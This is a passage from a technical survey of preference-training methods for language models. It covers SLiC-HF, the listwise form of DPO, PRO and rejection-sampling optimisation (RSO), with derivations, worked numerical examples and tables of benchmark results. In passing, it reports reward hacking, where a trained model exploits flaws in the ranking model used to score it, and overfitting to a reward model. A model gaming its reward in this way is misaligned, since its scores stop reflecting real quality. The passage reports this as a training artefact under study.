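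The comparison with PPO is less conclusive. Zhao and colleagues considered PPO hard to tune, so they used the summaries that OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter models had produced in 2020:

| 770M T5 model | OpenAI 6B model | Words | Win rate of T5 model | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 23.7 and 24.6 | 56% | 3.59 and 3.48 |
| SLiC-HF, reward model | PPO | 38.4 and 33.0 | 56% | 3.78 and 3.70 |
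| SLiC-HF, ranking model | PPO | 36.9 and 33.0 | 66% | 3.85 and 3.61 |

Only the 66% result is statistically significant. Before any preference training, SLiC-HF's SFT model already led OpenAI's 56 to 44, and the version with the reward model did no better than that against PPO.

SLiC-HF's 66% win rate partly reflects length. Its summaries were about four words longer, and at equal length the two methods performed about the same. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same bias in their results, where length explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7B PPO model and supervised learning.

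The comparison also isn't matched for resources, because the 770M SLiC-HF model was trained with an 11B ranking model, while PPO used a 6B reward model. Zhao and colleagues report that the ranking and reward models were about equally accurate, so the larger one may not have been much of an advantage.

A single set of old outputs is also a weak test of PPO. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details that affect its results. Their best 6.9B PPO model beat the human references nearly 80% of the time according to a GPT judge, but two runs with a 1B model over-optimised the reward and won less than 20% of the time.

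*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) later compared several training methods, though not PPO, by using each to train the same 770M model on new samples. PaLM 2 judged the summaries. SLiC, again in its reference-normalised form, was indistinguishable from DPO, winning 50.7% of their comparisons. Both beat a simpler reinforcement-learning method, a policy gradient with a KL penalty, about 73% of the time.

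### More candidates and larger models

Raising the number of candidates per post from 8 to 64 increased the ranker win rate by only 0.2 points, from 86.21% to 86.41%, and lengthened the summaries by two and a half words. One possible reason is that a tournament over 64 candidates draws about half its pairs, 32 of 63, from the first round, which pairs ordinary samples at random. The win rate may also have been too coarse a measure, since PaLM 2-L gained 2.5 points from 64 candidates in Liu and colleagues' tournament test.

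A larger model helped much more. Moving from 770 million to 11 billion parameters raised the win rate from 44.96% to 62.34% for SFT and from 86.21% to 96.10% for SLiC-HF.

### Memory and the case against value functions

Zhao and colleagues compared costs in terms of p, the number of parameters in the model being trained:

| | PPO | SLiC-HF, sample-rank | SLiC-HF, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | Reward, value, SFT | Ranking | None |
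| Summaries sampled | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Parameters in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated per step | 2p | p | p |

PPO and SLiC-HF's sample-rank variant generate similar numbers of summaries, but PPO has to update its model after every batch of 512 before it can sample the next. Sample-rank draws all its summaries from one frozen model, so it can process the whole training set in parallel. The model also encodes each post only once for all eight samples, which saves time when the input is much longer than the output.

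The ratio of 4p to p covers only the weights. With gradients and optimiser state included, PPO needs about 2.2 times as much memory as SLiC-HF, and DPO only about 1.1 times as much. The table also omits the ranking model, which is 14 times the size of the 770M model and has to make more than 800,000 comparisons before training starts.

Zhao and colleagues also argued that PPO's value function, or critic, is a poor fit for language. In an Atari game, a player needs to know which of many moves earned the final score, but in text, the critic has to predict from the first few words how good the finished summary will be. They expected its estimates to be noisy because human raters would find this task very hard. SLiC-HF compares only finished summaries, and they conjectured that this makes training more stable.

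SLiC-HF doesn't test its argument against the critic by running PPO with and without one. The analogy with human raters is also imperfect, because a critic learns from the rewards of many finished outputs and only has to predict their average. If the argument is right, it counts against the critic rather than reinforcement learning, since GRPO and similar methods later dropped the critic and kept the rest.

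## Plackett–Luce losses over whole rankings: DPO's listwise form and PRO, mid-2023

RRHF and SLiC-HF both break a list of candidates into pairs. Two papers from May and June 2023 instead introduced losses that fit the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking. Rafailov and colleagues derived one in an appendix to the DPO paper but ran no experiments with it. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a training method, PRO, on almost the same formula and tested it on dialogue.

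### The listwise form of DPO

The derivation starts, as for pairwise DPO, from the fact that at the optimum of the RLHF objective a response's reward is its reference-normalised score s plus a constant for the prompt:

$$r(x,y)=s(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here Z(x) is the normalising constant, which makes the optimal model's probabilities sum to 1. Putting this reward into stage k of the Plackett–Luce model gives

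$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}=\frac{Z(x)^{\beta}\,e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}Z(x)^{\beta}\,e^{s_j}}=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

Every term above and below the line has the same factor, so the factor cancels. This happens at every stage, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of the stages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

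The sum stops at K − 1 because the last stage has only one candidate left, so its loss is zero. With two candidates, the sum has one term, −log σ(s₁ − s₂), which is the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that s can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. The substitution therefore doesn't restrict which preferences the model can fit.

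Candidates A, B, C and D have scores of 1, −0.5, 0.5 and 0. For the label order A, B, C, D, the stages are:

| Stage | Candidates left | Correct choice | Probability of that choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 0.19 | 1.68 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The total loss is 2.94. Before training, when every score is zero, all 24 orders are equally likely and the loss is log 24, or 3.18. The model has therefore made little progress on this list, even though A already has the highest score. Most of the loss comes from stage 2, because B has the lowest score of the remaining candidates.

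A stage spreads the gradient differently from a set of separate pairs. Stage 1 raises A's score with strength 0.54 and lowers its rivals' scores by the same total, with C lowered by 0.28, D by 0.17 and B by 0.10, so the highest-scoring rival is lowered most. Three separate DPO pairs would raise A with strength 0.83, and that strength could keep growing with more rivals, while in a single stage it can never exceed 1.

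Rafailov and colleagues could have used this loss in their film-review experiment, where they sampled four completions per prompt and scored them with a classifier, but they split each list into six pairs. Other researchers have since used the listwise form. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026), for example, applies it to ranked chains of video captions.

### PRO's loss

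Song and colleagues started from the reward model. Since its training objective is to rank responses, they proposed training the language model on that objective directly. PRO contrasts the best response with all the others, removes it and repeats the contrast on those that remain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}e^{p_i}},\qquad p_i=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

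PRO's score p is the log-probability per token, as in RRHF. The four candidates score −1.9, −1.3, −2.05 and −3.6, and the stage losses are 1.35, 0.45 and 0.19, about 2.0 in total. The LiPO paper by Liu and colleagues treats PRO and DPO's listwise form as one loss, known in the search literature since 2008 as ListMLE. The formulas match, but the scores differ, which changes the errors that training corrects. The error that adds most to the loss is B scoring above A on PRO's scale, but B scoring below C and D on DPO's.

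Song and colleagues see an advantage in PRO making only K − 1 comparisons, three for this list, where a pairwise method makes six. This reduces computation only slightly in practice, because both kinds of method must compute the log-probabilities of the K responses, which takes most of the computation.

PRO has no reference model, and Song and colleagues don't derive this omission from the RLHF objective. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives such a derivation for a closely related method. If the objective replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which favors a spread-out distribution, then the reward at the optimum is a multiple of the plain log-probability plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels from the Plackett–Luce model as before. Because PRO divides each log-probability by the response's length, the derivation covers it exactly only if all candidates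 are equally long.

As in RRHF, an SFT term on the best response holds the model in place instead:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}},\qquad \lambda=0.05\,(K-1)^2$$

The weight λ is 0.05 for two candidates, 0.2 for three and 0.45 for four. As in RRHF, the printed SFT loss is a sum over tokens. For A, this sum adds 17 to a ranking loss of 2, while an average over tokens would add only 0.86.

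### Temperatures from reward gaps

The plain loss treats every lower-ranked response as equally wrong. Song and colleagues thought a slightly worse response should get a smaller penalty than a much worse one, so they divided each score by a temperature computed from the reward model's scores r:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{\exp\big(p_k/\mathcal{T}_k^k\big)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}\exp\big(p_i/\mathcal{T}_k^i\big)}$$

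$$\mathcal{T}_k^i=\frac{1}{r_k-r_i}\ \text{ for } i>k,\qquad \mathcal{T}_k^k=\min_{i>k}\mathcal{T}_k^i$$

Dividing by this temperature is the same as multiplying by the reward gap. The best remaining response has no gap with itself, so it gets the largest gap in its stage.

In stage 2 of the example, with the quality labels as rewards, B leads C by 0.1 and D by 0.5. The temperatures cut the downward gradient on C's score from 0.30 to 0.05 and leave the gradient on D's score at about 0.06. The upward gradient on B's score falls only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33.

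The upward and downward gradients therefore no longer balance. The plain loss, like BRIO's and DPO's, depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't stop all the probabilities from falling together. With temperatures and at least three candidates of unequal quality, raising all the scores together lowers the loss, so the ranking term acts a little like a likelihood term. With two candidates, both scores have the same multiplier, so the loss again depends only on their difference.

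### Results on the Helpful and Harmless data

Song and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B LLaMA model on about 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. To make rankings of three, they added a response from Alpaca or from ChatGPT to each pair and sorted the list with a 1.4B reward model. A different reward model, with 6.9B parameters, scored the results. This is a better design than using one model for both jobs, as RRHF did, although both models came from the OpenAssistant project and may share biases. The average scores, on a scale to 100, were:

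| Method | Original pairs | Plus an Alpaca response | Plus a ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF with PPO | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 45.00 | 47.15 | 55.58 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

Chain of Hindsight trains the model on good and bad responses, using words in the prompt to mark which is which. For comparison, Alpaca scored 52.72 and ChatGPT 68.48 with no further training.

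PRO led in all three settings. It beat RRHF by 3.1 to 4.9 points. Its margin over SFT trained on the best response varied more, at 6.5 points on the original pairs, 1.1 with Alpaca's responses and 4.1 with ChatGPT's. RRHF did worse than SFT on both three-response sets, which is consistent with the mathematics experiments, where its ranking loss hurt performance at full weight. The PPO baseline gained only 0.1 points over SFT on the original pairs, so it was probably poorly tuned. DPO, then a month old, was not among the baselines.

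Better data had a larger effect than the choice of loss. Adding ChatGPT's responses raised SFT by 15.0 points and PRO by 12.6, while replacing SFT with PRO on the same data added 4.1.

Human raters and GPT-4 also compared PRO with RRHF, both trained on the original pairs. GPT-4 preferred PRO by 61% to 36%, and people by 40% to 22.5%, with the rest tied. The human percentages for each of the data's four subsets are all multiples of 5, which suggests 20 prompts per subset. If so, PRO won 32 comparisons and lost 18, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. When people compared PRO with the dataset's preferred responses, they chose PRO 22.5% of the time and the dataset 21.25%, which is effectively a tie, although Song and colleagues write that people found PRO's responses better.

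### Longer rankings

Song and colleagues argue that a longer ranking brings training closer to the real goal of picking the best response out of all possible ones. They tested rankings of up to five responses, adding some from Alpaca, from ChatGPT or from a mixture that included Curie, a weaker OpenAI model.

Longer rankings generally helped, but the gain depended on the source of the added responses. With Alpaca alone, one extra response gave most of the benefit, while with ChatGPT every extra response helped. Variety also had some value. At length four, adding one response from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, although Curie's were worse on average. Song and colleagues suggest that poor examples show the model what to avoid.

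These results don't isolate the effect of ranking length. A strong new response often becomes the target of the SFT term, and that term's weight grows 16-fold from length two to length five, while the ranking loss goes from one stage to four. Part of the gain may come from more imitation of better answers.

Adding responses from the model being trained gave mixed results. The score fell from 55.35 to 54.20 on the original pairs and from 58.72 to 57.44 on the Alpaca data, but rose from 67.97 to 68.36 on the ChatGPT data. Song and colleagues had to keep the new response from ranking first, because otherwise the model overfitted the reward model that ranked the responses.

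A later experiment also found no clear benefit from longer lists when all the candidates came from one model. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, had Qwen3 models generate two or four responses per prompt during training, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the Plackett–Luce loss. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The 8B model won 25.0% of the time after training on lists of two and 23.8% after lists of four, while the 0.6B model won 7.8% and 5.9%.

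### Which parts of the loss matter

Song and colleagues also removed parts of PRO one at a time. The reward scores were:

| Version | Original pairs | Plus an Alpaca response | Plus a ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |
| No temperatures | 55.04 | 58.40 | 68.40 |
| No SFT term | 53.25 | 59.71 | 67.84 |
| Neither | 46.17 | 32.33 | 43.16 |
| First stage only | – | 58.11 | 67.75 |

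Removing both the temperatures and the SFT term severely damaged the model, but removing only one did little harm to the reward. Song and colleagues explain that both keep training from punishing near-equal responses too hard. The unbalanced gradients are another likely reason, since either the SFT term or the temperatures can stop all the probabilities from sinking together. The text-quality scores fit this second explanation. Without the SFT term, BLEU against the dataset's preferred responses fell from 21.54 to 9.85 on the original pairs, where the temperatures can't prevent that sinking. It fell much less on the lists of three, from 22.11 to 18.29 and from 23.07 to 21.84.

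Nearly all the benefit came from the first stage. Dropping the second stage lowered the score by 0.6 points on the Alpaca data and 0.2 on the ChatGPT data, differences that could be noise. A loss with only the first stage is still a proper likelihood. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that this likelihood is the probability that the top response comes first, with the others in any order. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) found a similar pattern for pairwise losses in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, where training on all pairs in a list gave no significant gain over comparing only the best response with each of the others.

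### Forced orderings

The later stages add little value, which points to a weakness of the Plackett–Luce likelihood. With eight candidates, the likelihood has seven stages, and the last four only order the five worst responses. A user will rarely see any of these responses, yet part of the training gradient goes toward ordering them.

The likelihood also requires a strict order, although Liu and colleagues point out that tied labels are common in ranking data. In the four-candidate list, B and C are nearly tied, and a label difference of 0.1 decides their order. Under the order A, B, C, D, the three stages of DPO's listwise form together lower C's score with strength 0.41, but under A, C, B, D they raise it with strength 0.22.

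PRO's temperatures reduce this problem. If two responses have equal rewards, their gap is zero, and the stage that ranks one of them first no longer lowers the other's score. But the loss still has to rank one of them first. Later methods drop the strict order and allow ties or partial orders. *Beyond Pairs* (2026), for example, uses a graph of preferences.

To test how much wrong orderings hurt training, Wu and colleagues corrupted the training rankings in UltraFeedback, a dataset with four scored responses per prompt. They either swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores or moved a lower-ranked response to first place. They then measured how well the trained models ranked responses on clean data, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation.

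| Training rankings | 0.6B, DPO | 0.6B, Plackett–Luce | 8B, DPO | 8B, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| Wrong response first in every list | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

Swapping near ties in every list lowered the Plackett–Luce score by about 0.04, and the score for DPO, which trained on one pair per list, fell by nearly as much. Forcing an order between similar responses therefore did limited damage to ranking on lists of four, though the test didn't measure the quality of the text the models write. Putting a wrong response first did far more harm, because the first stage of the loss then contrasts a poor answer with every better one.

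## Rejection-sampling optimisation (RSO), September 2023

SLiC-HF and DPO appeared in the same month and differed in both their loss and their usual source of training pairs, so comparing them could not show which difference mattered. Liu and colleagues at Google separated the two differences in the paper that also tested SLiC-HF's tournaments. They wrote both losses in a common form and proposed a new source of pairs, statistical rejection sampling, which gives rejection-sampling optimisation (RSO) its name. In their main experiment, they trained a model with every combination of three losses and three sources of pairs.

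### DPO as logistic regression and SLiC as a support vector machine

Predicting which response in a preference pair a judge will prefer is a binary classification problem. The classifier's input is the difference between the responses' scores, which can be computed from a language model's log-probabilities.

Statisticians have two standard ways to fit such a classifier. Logistic regression minimises the logistic loss, and a support vector machine (SVM) minimises the hinge loss. DPO is logistic regression with a fixed slope and no constant term, and SLiC is almost an SVM. Let d be the preferred response's lead in log-probability under the model in training, and d_ref its lead under the reference model. The three losses are

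$$\text{hinge (SLiC): }\max(0,\ 1-\gamma d)$$

$$\text{hinge-norm: }\max\big(0,\ 1-\gamma(d-d_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

$$\text{logistic (DPO): }\log\big(1+e^{-\gamma(d-d_{\mathrm{ref}})}\big)$$

The hinge-norm loss, which later sources often call SLiC-HF, was new. The constant γ multiplies the lead, so the hinge losses require a lead of 1/γ. DPO sets γ equal to β, but Liu and colleagues tuned it separately.

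Candidates A and D show what dividing by the reference model does. With γ = 1 for the raw hinge loss and 0.5 for the other two, the losses for preferring A over D are:

| Loss | Scaled lead of A over D | Loss | Gradient strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hinge-norm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

D's lead over A was 4 under the reference model, and training has cut it to 2. The raw hinge loss is positive because D is still ahead. The normalised losses measure only the change since training began, which favours A by 2. That change meets the hinge-norm margin, but the logistic loss still pushes gently in A's favour. Setting γ to 0.5 in the raw hinge loss would give 2 instead of 3, so γ doesn't explain the disagreement.

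Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05 in their experiments, which raises the margin to 20 units of log-probability. The three losses for A and D are then 1.1, 0.9 and 0.64. With such a wide margin, the hinge-norm gradient has constant size for almost every pair, and the logistic loss is nearly linear for small leads. This probably explains why the two normalised losses gave similar results.

SLiC is not an exact SVM because it adds a cross-entropy term and picks pairs by tournament. Liu and colleagues dropped the cross-entropy term after finding that weights from 0 to 500 all gave win rates between 67.3% and 67.8%, as judged by PaLM 2-L. BRIO and RRHF, by contrast, failed without their cross-entropy terms.

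### Drawing pairs from the optimal policy

The solution of the RLHF objective, or optimal policy, is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where the SFT model serves as the reference model and Z(x) is the normalising constant. DPO estimates this distribution from preference pairs. Liu and colleagues argued that the best pairs for estimating a distribution are drawn from that distribution. DPO's human comparisons usually come from other models, and SLiC-HF's samples come from the SFT model. Nobody can collect human comparisons of the optimal policy's responses before training, so RSO approximates them:

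1. Train a pairwise ranking model on the human comparisons.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT model.
3. Score each response by how likely it is to beat a randomly chosen baseline response.
4. Accept or reject responses at random, favouring high scores, until 8 remain.
5. Form four pairs from the 8, label them with the ranking model and train on them.

The ranking model outputs only the probability ρ that one response beats another. If the second response is a baseline with a reward of zero, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first a reward of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

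The fourth step is a standard statistical technique for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It draws from an easier distribution, here the SFT model, and accepts each draw with probability π_r/(Mπ_sft), where M is the smallest number that keeps this ratio at or below 1 for every response. A response's chance of being drawn and accepted is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{M}$$

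M is the same for every response, so the accepted responses follow π_r. The rule can be computed because the unknown Z(x) cancels. The ratio π_r/π_sft is e^{r/β}/Z(x), and M is its largest value, e^{r_max/β}/Z(x), so

$$P(\text{accept }y)=\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

With the quality labels as rewards and β = 0.5, the first-round acceptance probabilities are 1 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.20 for D. The algorithm removes accepted responses from the pool and recalculates r_max for the next round. If the first round accepts only A, the probabilities become 1 for B, 0.82 for C and 0.37 for D. Every round accepts at least the best remaining response.

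The constant β sets how strongly the reward affects which responses are kept. As β approaches zero, only the best remaining response passes in each round, and the algorithm keeps the 8 best of 64. If it kept only one response, this would be best-of-n sampling. As β grows, every response passes, and the result is plain sampling from the SFT model.

RSO's setting of β = 0.5 is already fairly strict. It squares the odds of beating the baseline, so a response with a 90% chance of beating it is 81 times as likely to pass in the first round as one with a 50% chance. Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on Reddit TL;DR, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the ranking model.

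The accepted responses only approximate samples from the optimal policy. RSO takes r_max from the sampled candidates rather than from all possible responses, so the derivation is exact only as the number of candidates approaches infinity. RSO also draws the candidates from a sharpened version of the SFT model, using a temperature of 0.7 and allowing only the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

RSO needs 64 samples and 67 ranking-model calls per prompt, compared with 8 and 7 for SLiC-HF's sample-rank recipe. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time, because they happen once and the ranking model outputs a single token per call.

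### Three losses and three sources of pairs

The experiment used a T5 model with 770 million parameters on TL;DR and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. The three sources were the original human comparisons, 8 samples from the SFT model, and the 8 responses left after rejection sampling.

Three automatic judges compared each trained model's responses with the target responses. The first was the 11-billion-parameter ranking model that labelled the training pairs. The second, called the gold reward model, was a PaLM 2-S model trained on the same human comparisons. The third was PaLM 2-L, which received only a few worked examples in its prompt. The win rates, in per cent, were:

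| Loss | Pairs | TL;DR: ranker | Gold | PaLM 2-L | Helpful: ranker | Gold | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Given | 84.35 | 76.09 | 67.72 | 51.63 | 36.13 | 24.01 |
| | SFT samples | 88.63 | 78.14 | 69.02 | 85.09 | 58.65 | 39.56 |
| | Rejection sampling | 92.37 | 82.22 | 71.86 | 86.94 | 59.15 | 40.98 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | Given | 86.92 | 79.76 | 60.54 | 35.95 | 27.56 | 15.69 |
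| | SFT samples | 90.15 | 80.19 | 67.34 | 80.82 | 54.55 | 30.66 |
| | Rejection sampling | 93.36 | 84.40 | 69.26 | 82.21 | 55.22 | 32.56 |
| Hinge-norm | Given | 83.93 | 76.43 | 66.63 | 49.55 | 37.23 | 22.89 |
| | SFT samples | 88.04 | 76.57 | 68.46 | 82.40 | 56.55 | 35.96 |
| | Rejection sampling | 92.80 | 83.45 | 70.84 | 84.44 | 57.75 | 38.58 |

On the Helpful data, most of DPO's gain came from replacing the given pairs with SFT samples, which raised its win rate, as judged by PaLM 2-L, by 15.6 points. Rejection sampling added another 1.4 points. On TL;DR, rejection sampling added more (2.8 points) than the switch to SFT samples (1.3 points).

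Moving from the given pairs to SFT samples changes the responses, but it also replaces human labels with the ranking model's and, on TL;DR, changes the set of prompts. Adding rejection sampling changes only the responses, so its effect is easier to isolate. It raised the win rate, as judged by PaLM 2-L, in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

The choice of loss had a smaller but consistent effect. For every source of pairs on both tasks, PaLM 2-L rated logistic highest, hinge-norm second and raw hinge lowest. The gap between the two normalised losses was at most 3.6 points. Switching from raw hinge to hinge-norm added 5 to 7 points on the Helpful data and 1 to 6 on TL;DR.

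On TL;DR, the raw hinge loss with rejection sampling had the highest win rate of the nine combinations according to both the ranking model and the gold model, but PaLM 2-L rated it below both normalised losses. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, as they did with SLiC-HF's direct recipe. The gold model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ranking model, so it probably shares its biases and is a weak check. On the Helpful data, all three judges ranked the raw hinge loss last for every source of pairs.

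Fine-tuning on the best sample, as in one round of RAFT, reached only 53.77% on TL;DR and 24.99% on the Helpful data according to PaLM 2-L. ReST, which fine-tunes on every sample above a reward threshold, reached 34.36% and 15.58%.

### Human ratings

For the two normalised losses, Liu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose the best of three responses, one from each source of pairs, and to rate each from 1 to 5. Three people judged each item. The table gives the share of items on which each source won, with its average rating in brackets.

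| Task | Loss | Given pairs | SFT samples | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Logistic | 21% (3.84) | 10% (3.74) | 48% (4.02) |
| TL;DR | Hinge-norm | 21% (3.80) | 11% (3.68) | 46% (3.97) |
| Helpful | Logistic | 15% (3.04) | 22% (3.21) | 31% (3.37) |
| Helpful | Hinge-norm | 13% (3.33) | 22% (3.56) | 33% (3.60) |

Human evaluation showed a larger benefit from rejection sampling than evaluation by PaLM 2-L did. On TL;DR, human raters preferred the model trained on human comparisons to the one trained on plain SFT samples, so all of RSO's gain came from rejection sampling. On the Helpful data with the logistic loss, switching from human comparisons to SFT samples and then adding rejection sampling each raised the average rating by about the same amount, 0.17 and 0.16.

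### Larger models and a new task

With an 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL model and the logistic loss, the choice of pairs hardly mattered on TL;DR. The win rates, as judged by PaLM 2-L, were 85.03% for the given pairs, 85.66% for SFT samples and 86.01% for rejection sampling. Using the larger model instead of the 770M one raised the win rate for the given pairs by 17 points. On the Helpful data, the corresponding win rates were 52.80%, 66.79% and 70.26%. Rejection sampling added 3.5 points over SFT samples there, compared with 1.4 points for the 770M model.

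RSO also transferred to a new task. Liu and colleagues used the model and ranker trained on Reddit posts to generate training pairs for CNN/DailyMail articles, without using any of that dataset's summaries. DPO's win rate on these articles was 37.36% with the Reddit comparisons as training data, 38.63% with news summaries sampled from the SFT model and 39.71% with rejection sampling. With hinge-norm, the three figures were 33.91%, 40.63% and 42.18%.

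### What explains the gain

The argument for sampling from the optimal policy is weaker than the results. Liu and colleagues themselves point out that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that one response beats another regardless of how the pair was chosen. If people's preferences follow the formula exactly and data are unlimited, DPO should reach the same solution from any source that gives every response some chance of appearing. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, and also showed that the solution depends on the source if preferences depart from Bradley–Terry.

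Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 60%. Bradley–Terry can't fit all three, because the first two imply 69% for A over C. If nearly all the samples are B, the useful pairs nearly always contain B, and the fitted model predicts 69% for A over C. If B is rare, most useful pairs are A and C, and the model predicts 60%.

Real preferences rarely fit the formula exactly, so the source of pairs matters, but the optimal policy isn't necessarily the best source. Chen and colleagues also show that more even sampling makes DPO's solution less concentrated on a few responses. Rejection sampling favours high-scoring responses, so it may reduce variety, which the RSO experiments did not measure.

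With limited data, coverage is a better reason to care where the responses come from. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the DPO loss does not constrain responses absent from the data, so a model can minimise the loss and still behave arbitrarily on them. In practice, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones, but the analysis suggests that pairs should include text the model is likely to write as well as good responses. SFT samples provide the likely text, and rejection sampling adds more good responses.

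The quality of the preferred response may matter most. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the DPO solution without assuming Bradley–Terry:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the trained model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. In the experiments, improving the chosen responses consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. The formula assumes that the two responses are drawn independently, which isn't true of RSO's pairs, so the experiments are a better guide for RSO.

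RSO's ablation also suggests that good samples matter more than sampling exactly from the optimal policy. With PaLM 2-L as the evaluator, RSO's win rate was only 0.8 points higher than a full tournament's over 64 SFT samples, which also favours the best responses. The paper reports both 69.02% and 68.51% for what appears to be the same run with SFT samples, so this gap is close to the noise.

### Whether a model's own samples are always better

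Later experiments mostly support training on the model's own samples. *3D-Properties* (2024) found that mixing in responses from outside the model made DPO worse on mathematics problems. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), pairing chosen responses from a strong outside model with rejected responses from the model in training worked less well than using only the model's own samples, although the outside responses generally had higher rewards. In *CroCo* (2026), the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own samples. With samples from another model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often about zero.

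These results complicate the claim that better chosen responses are enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the answer depends on the model. They used one reward model to label both kinds of pairs, which removes a confound in the RSO experiment. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, adjusted for length:

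| Model | Before training | Existing pairs | Model's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59% | 27.73% | 34.04% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.12% | 20.77% | 13.70% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81% | 5.97% | 4.21% |

Training on its own samples gave Llama-3 three times the gain it got from existing pairs, but the same approach gave Zephyr less than half the gain and made Phi-2 worse. After Zephyr had trained on the existing pairs, a second round on its own samples raised it to 33.28%, compared with 23.77% for a second round on existing pairs. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn the preferences, and then high-quality examples close to its own output. RSO's T5 models don't obviously fit this account, because even the small one gained a lot from its own samples on the Helpful data.

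*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) instead proposes that a model's own samples help mainly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. The large gain on Helpful dialogues is a counterexample, although the change of labeller may account for part of that gain.

### Later uses of rejection sampling

Researchers have since combined RSO's sampling step with other losses. *LIRE* (2024) used it to select 4 of 8 Alpaca responses to each prompt in Anthropic's dialogue data, then trained on the selected responses with each of three losses. The average reward was −0.88 for SLiC-HF, −0.83 for DPO and −0.76 for LIRE's own listwise loss, so the choice of loss still mattered after rejection sampling.

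Other papers changed the sampling rule. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed a version with several rejection steps and an iterative form of DPO. They report that their methods beat DPO and RSO in experiments that started from a 7-billion-parameter model. *PILAF* (2025) uses a rule that matches plain sampling while the model equals its reference, then departs from plain sampling as training proceeds. In the second round of iterative DPO, it reached the baselines' final reward with about 40% less training time.

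The technique later spread to reasoning models. *Ada-RS* (2026) trains a student model to reason at length only when a question needs it. It applies rejection sampling to whole pairs of a teacher model's answers, using rewards for both correctness and efficiency, and then trains the student on the accepted pairs with DPO. Another version accepts groups of answers and uses them for reinforcement learning instead.

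## Learning-to-rank objectives: LiPO and its successors, from February 2024

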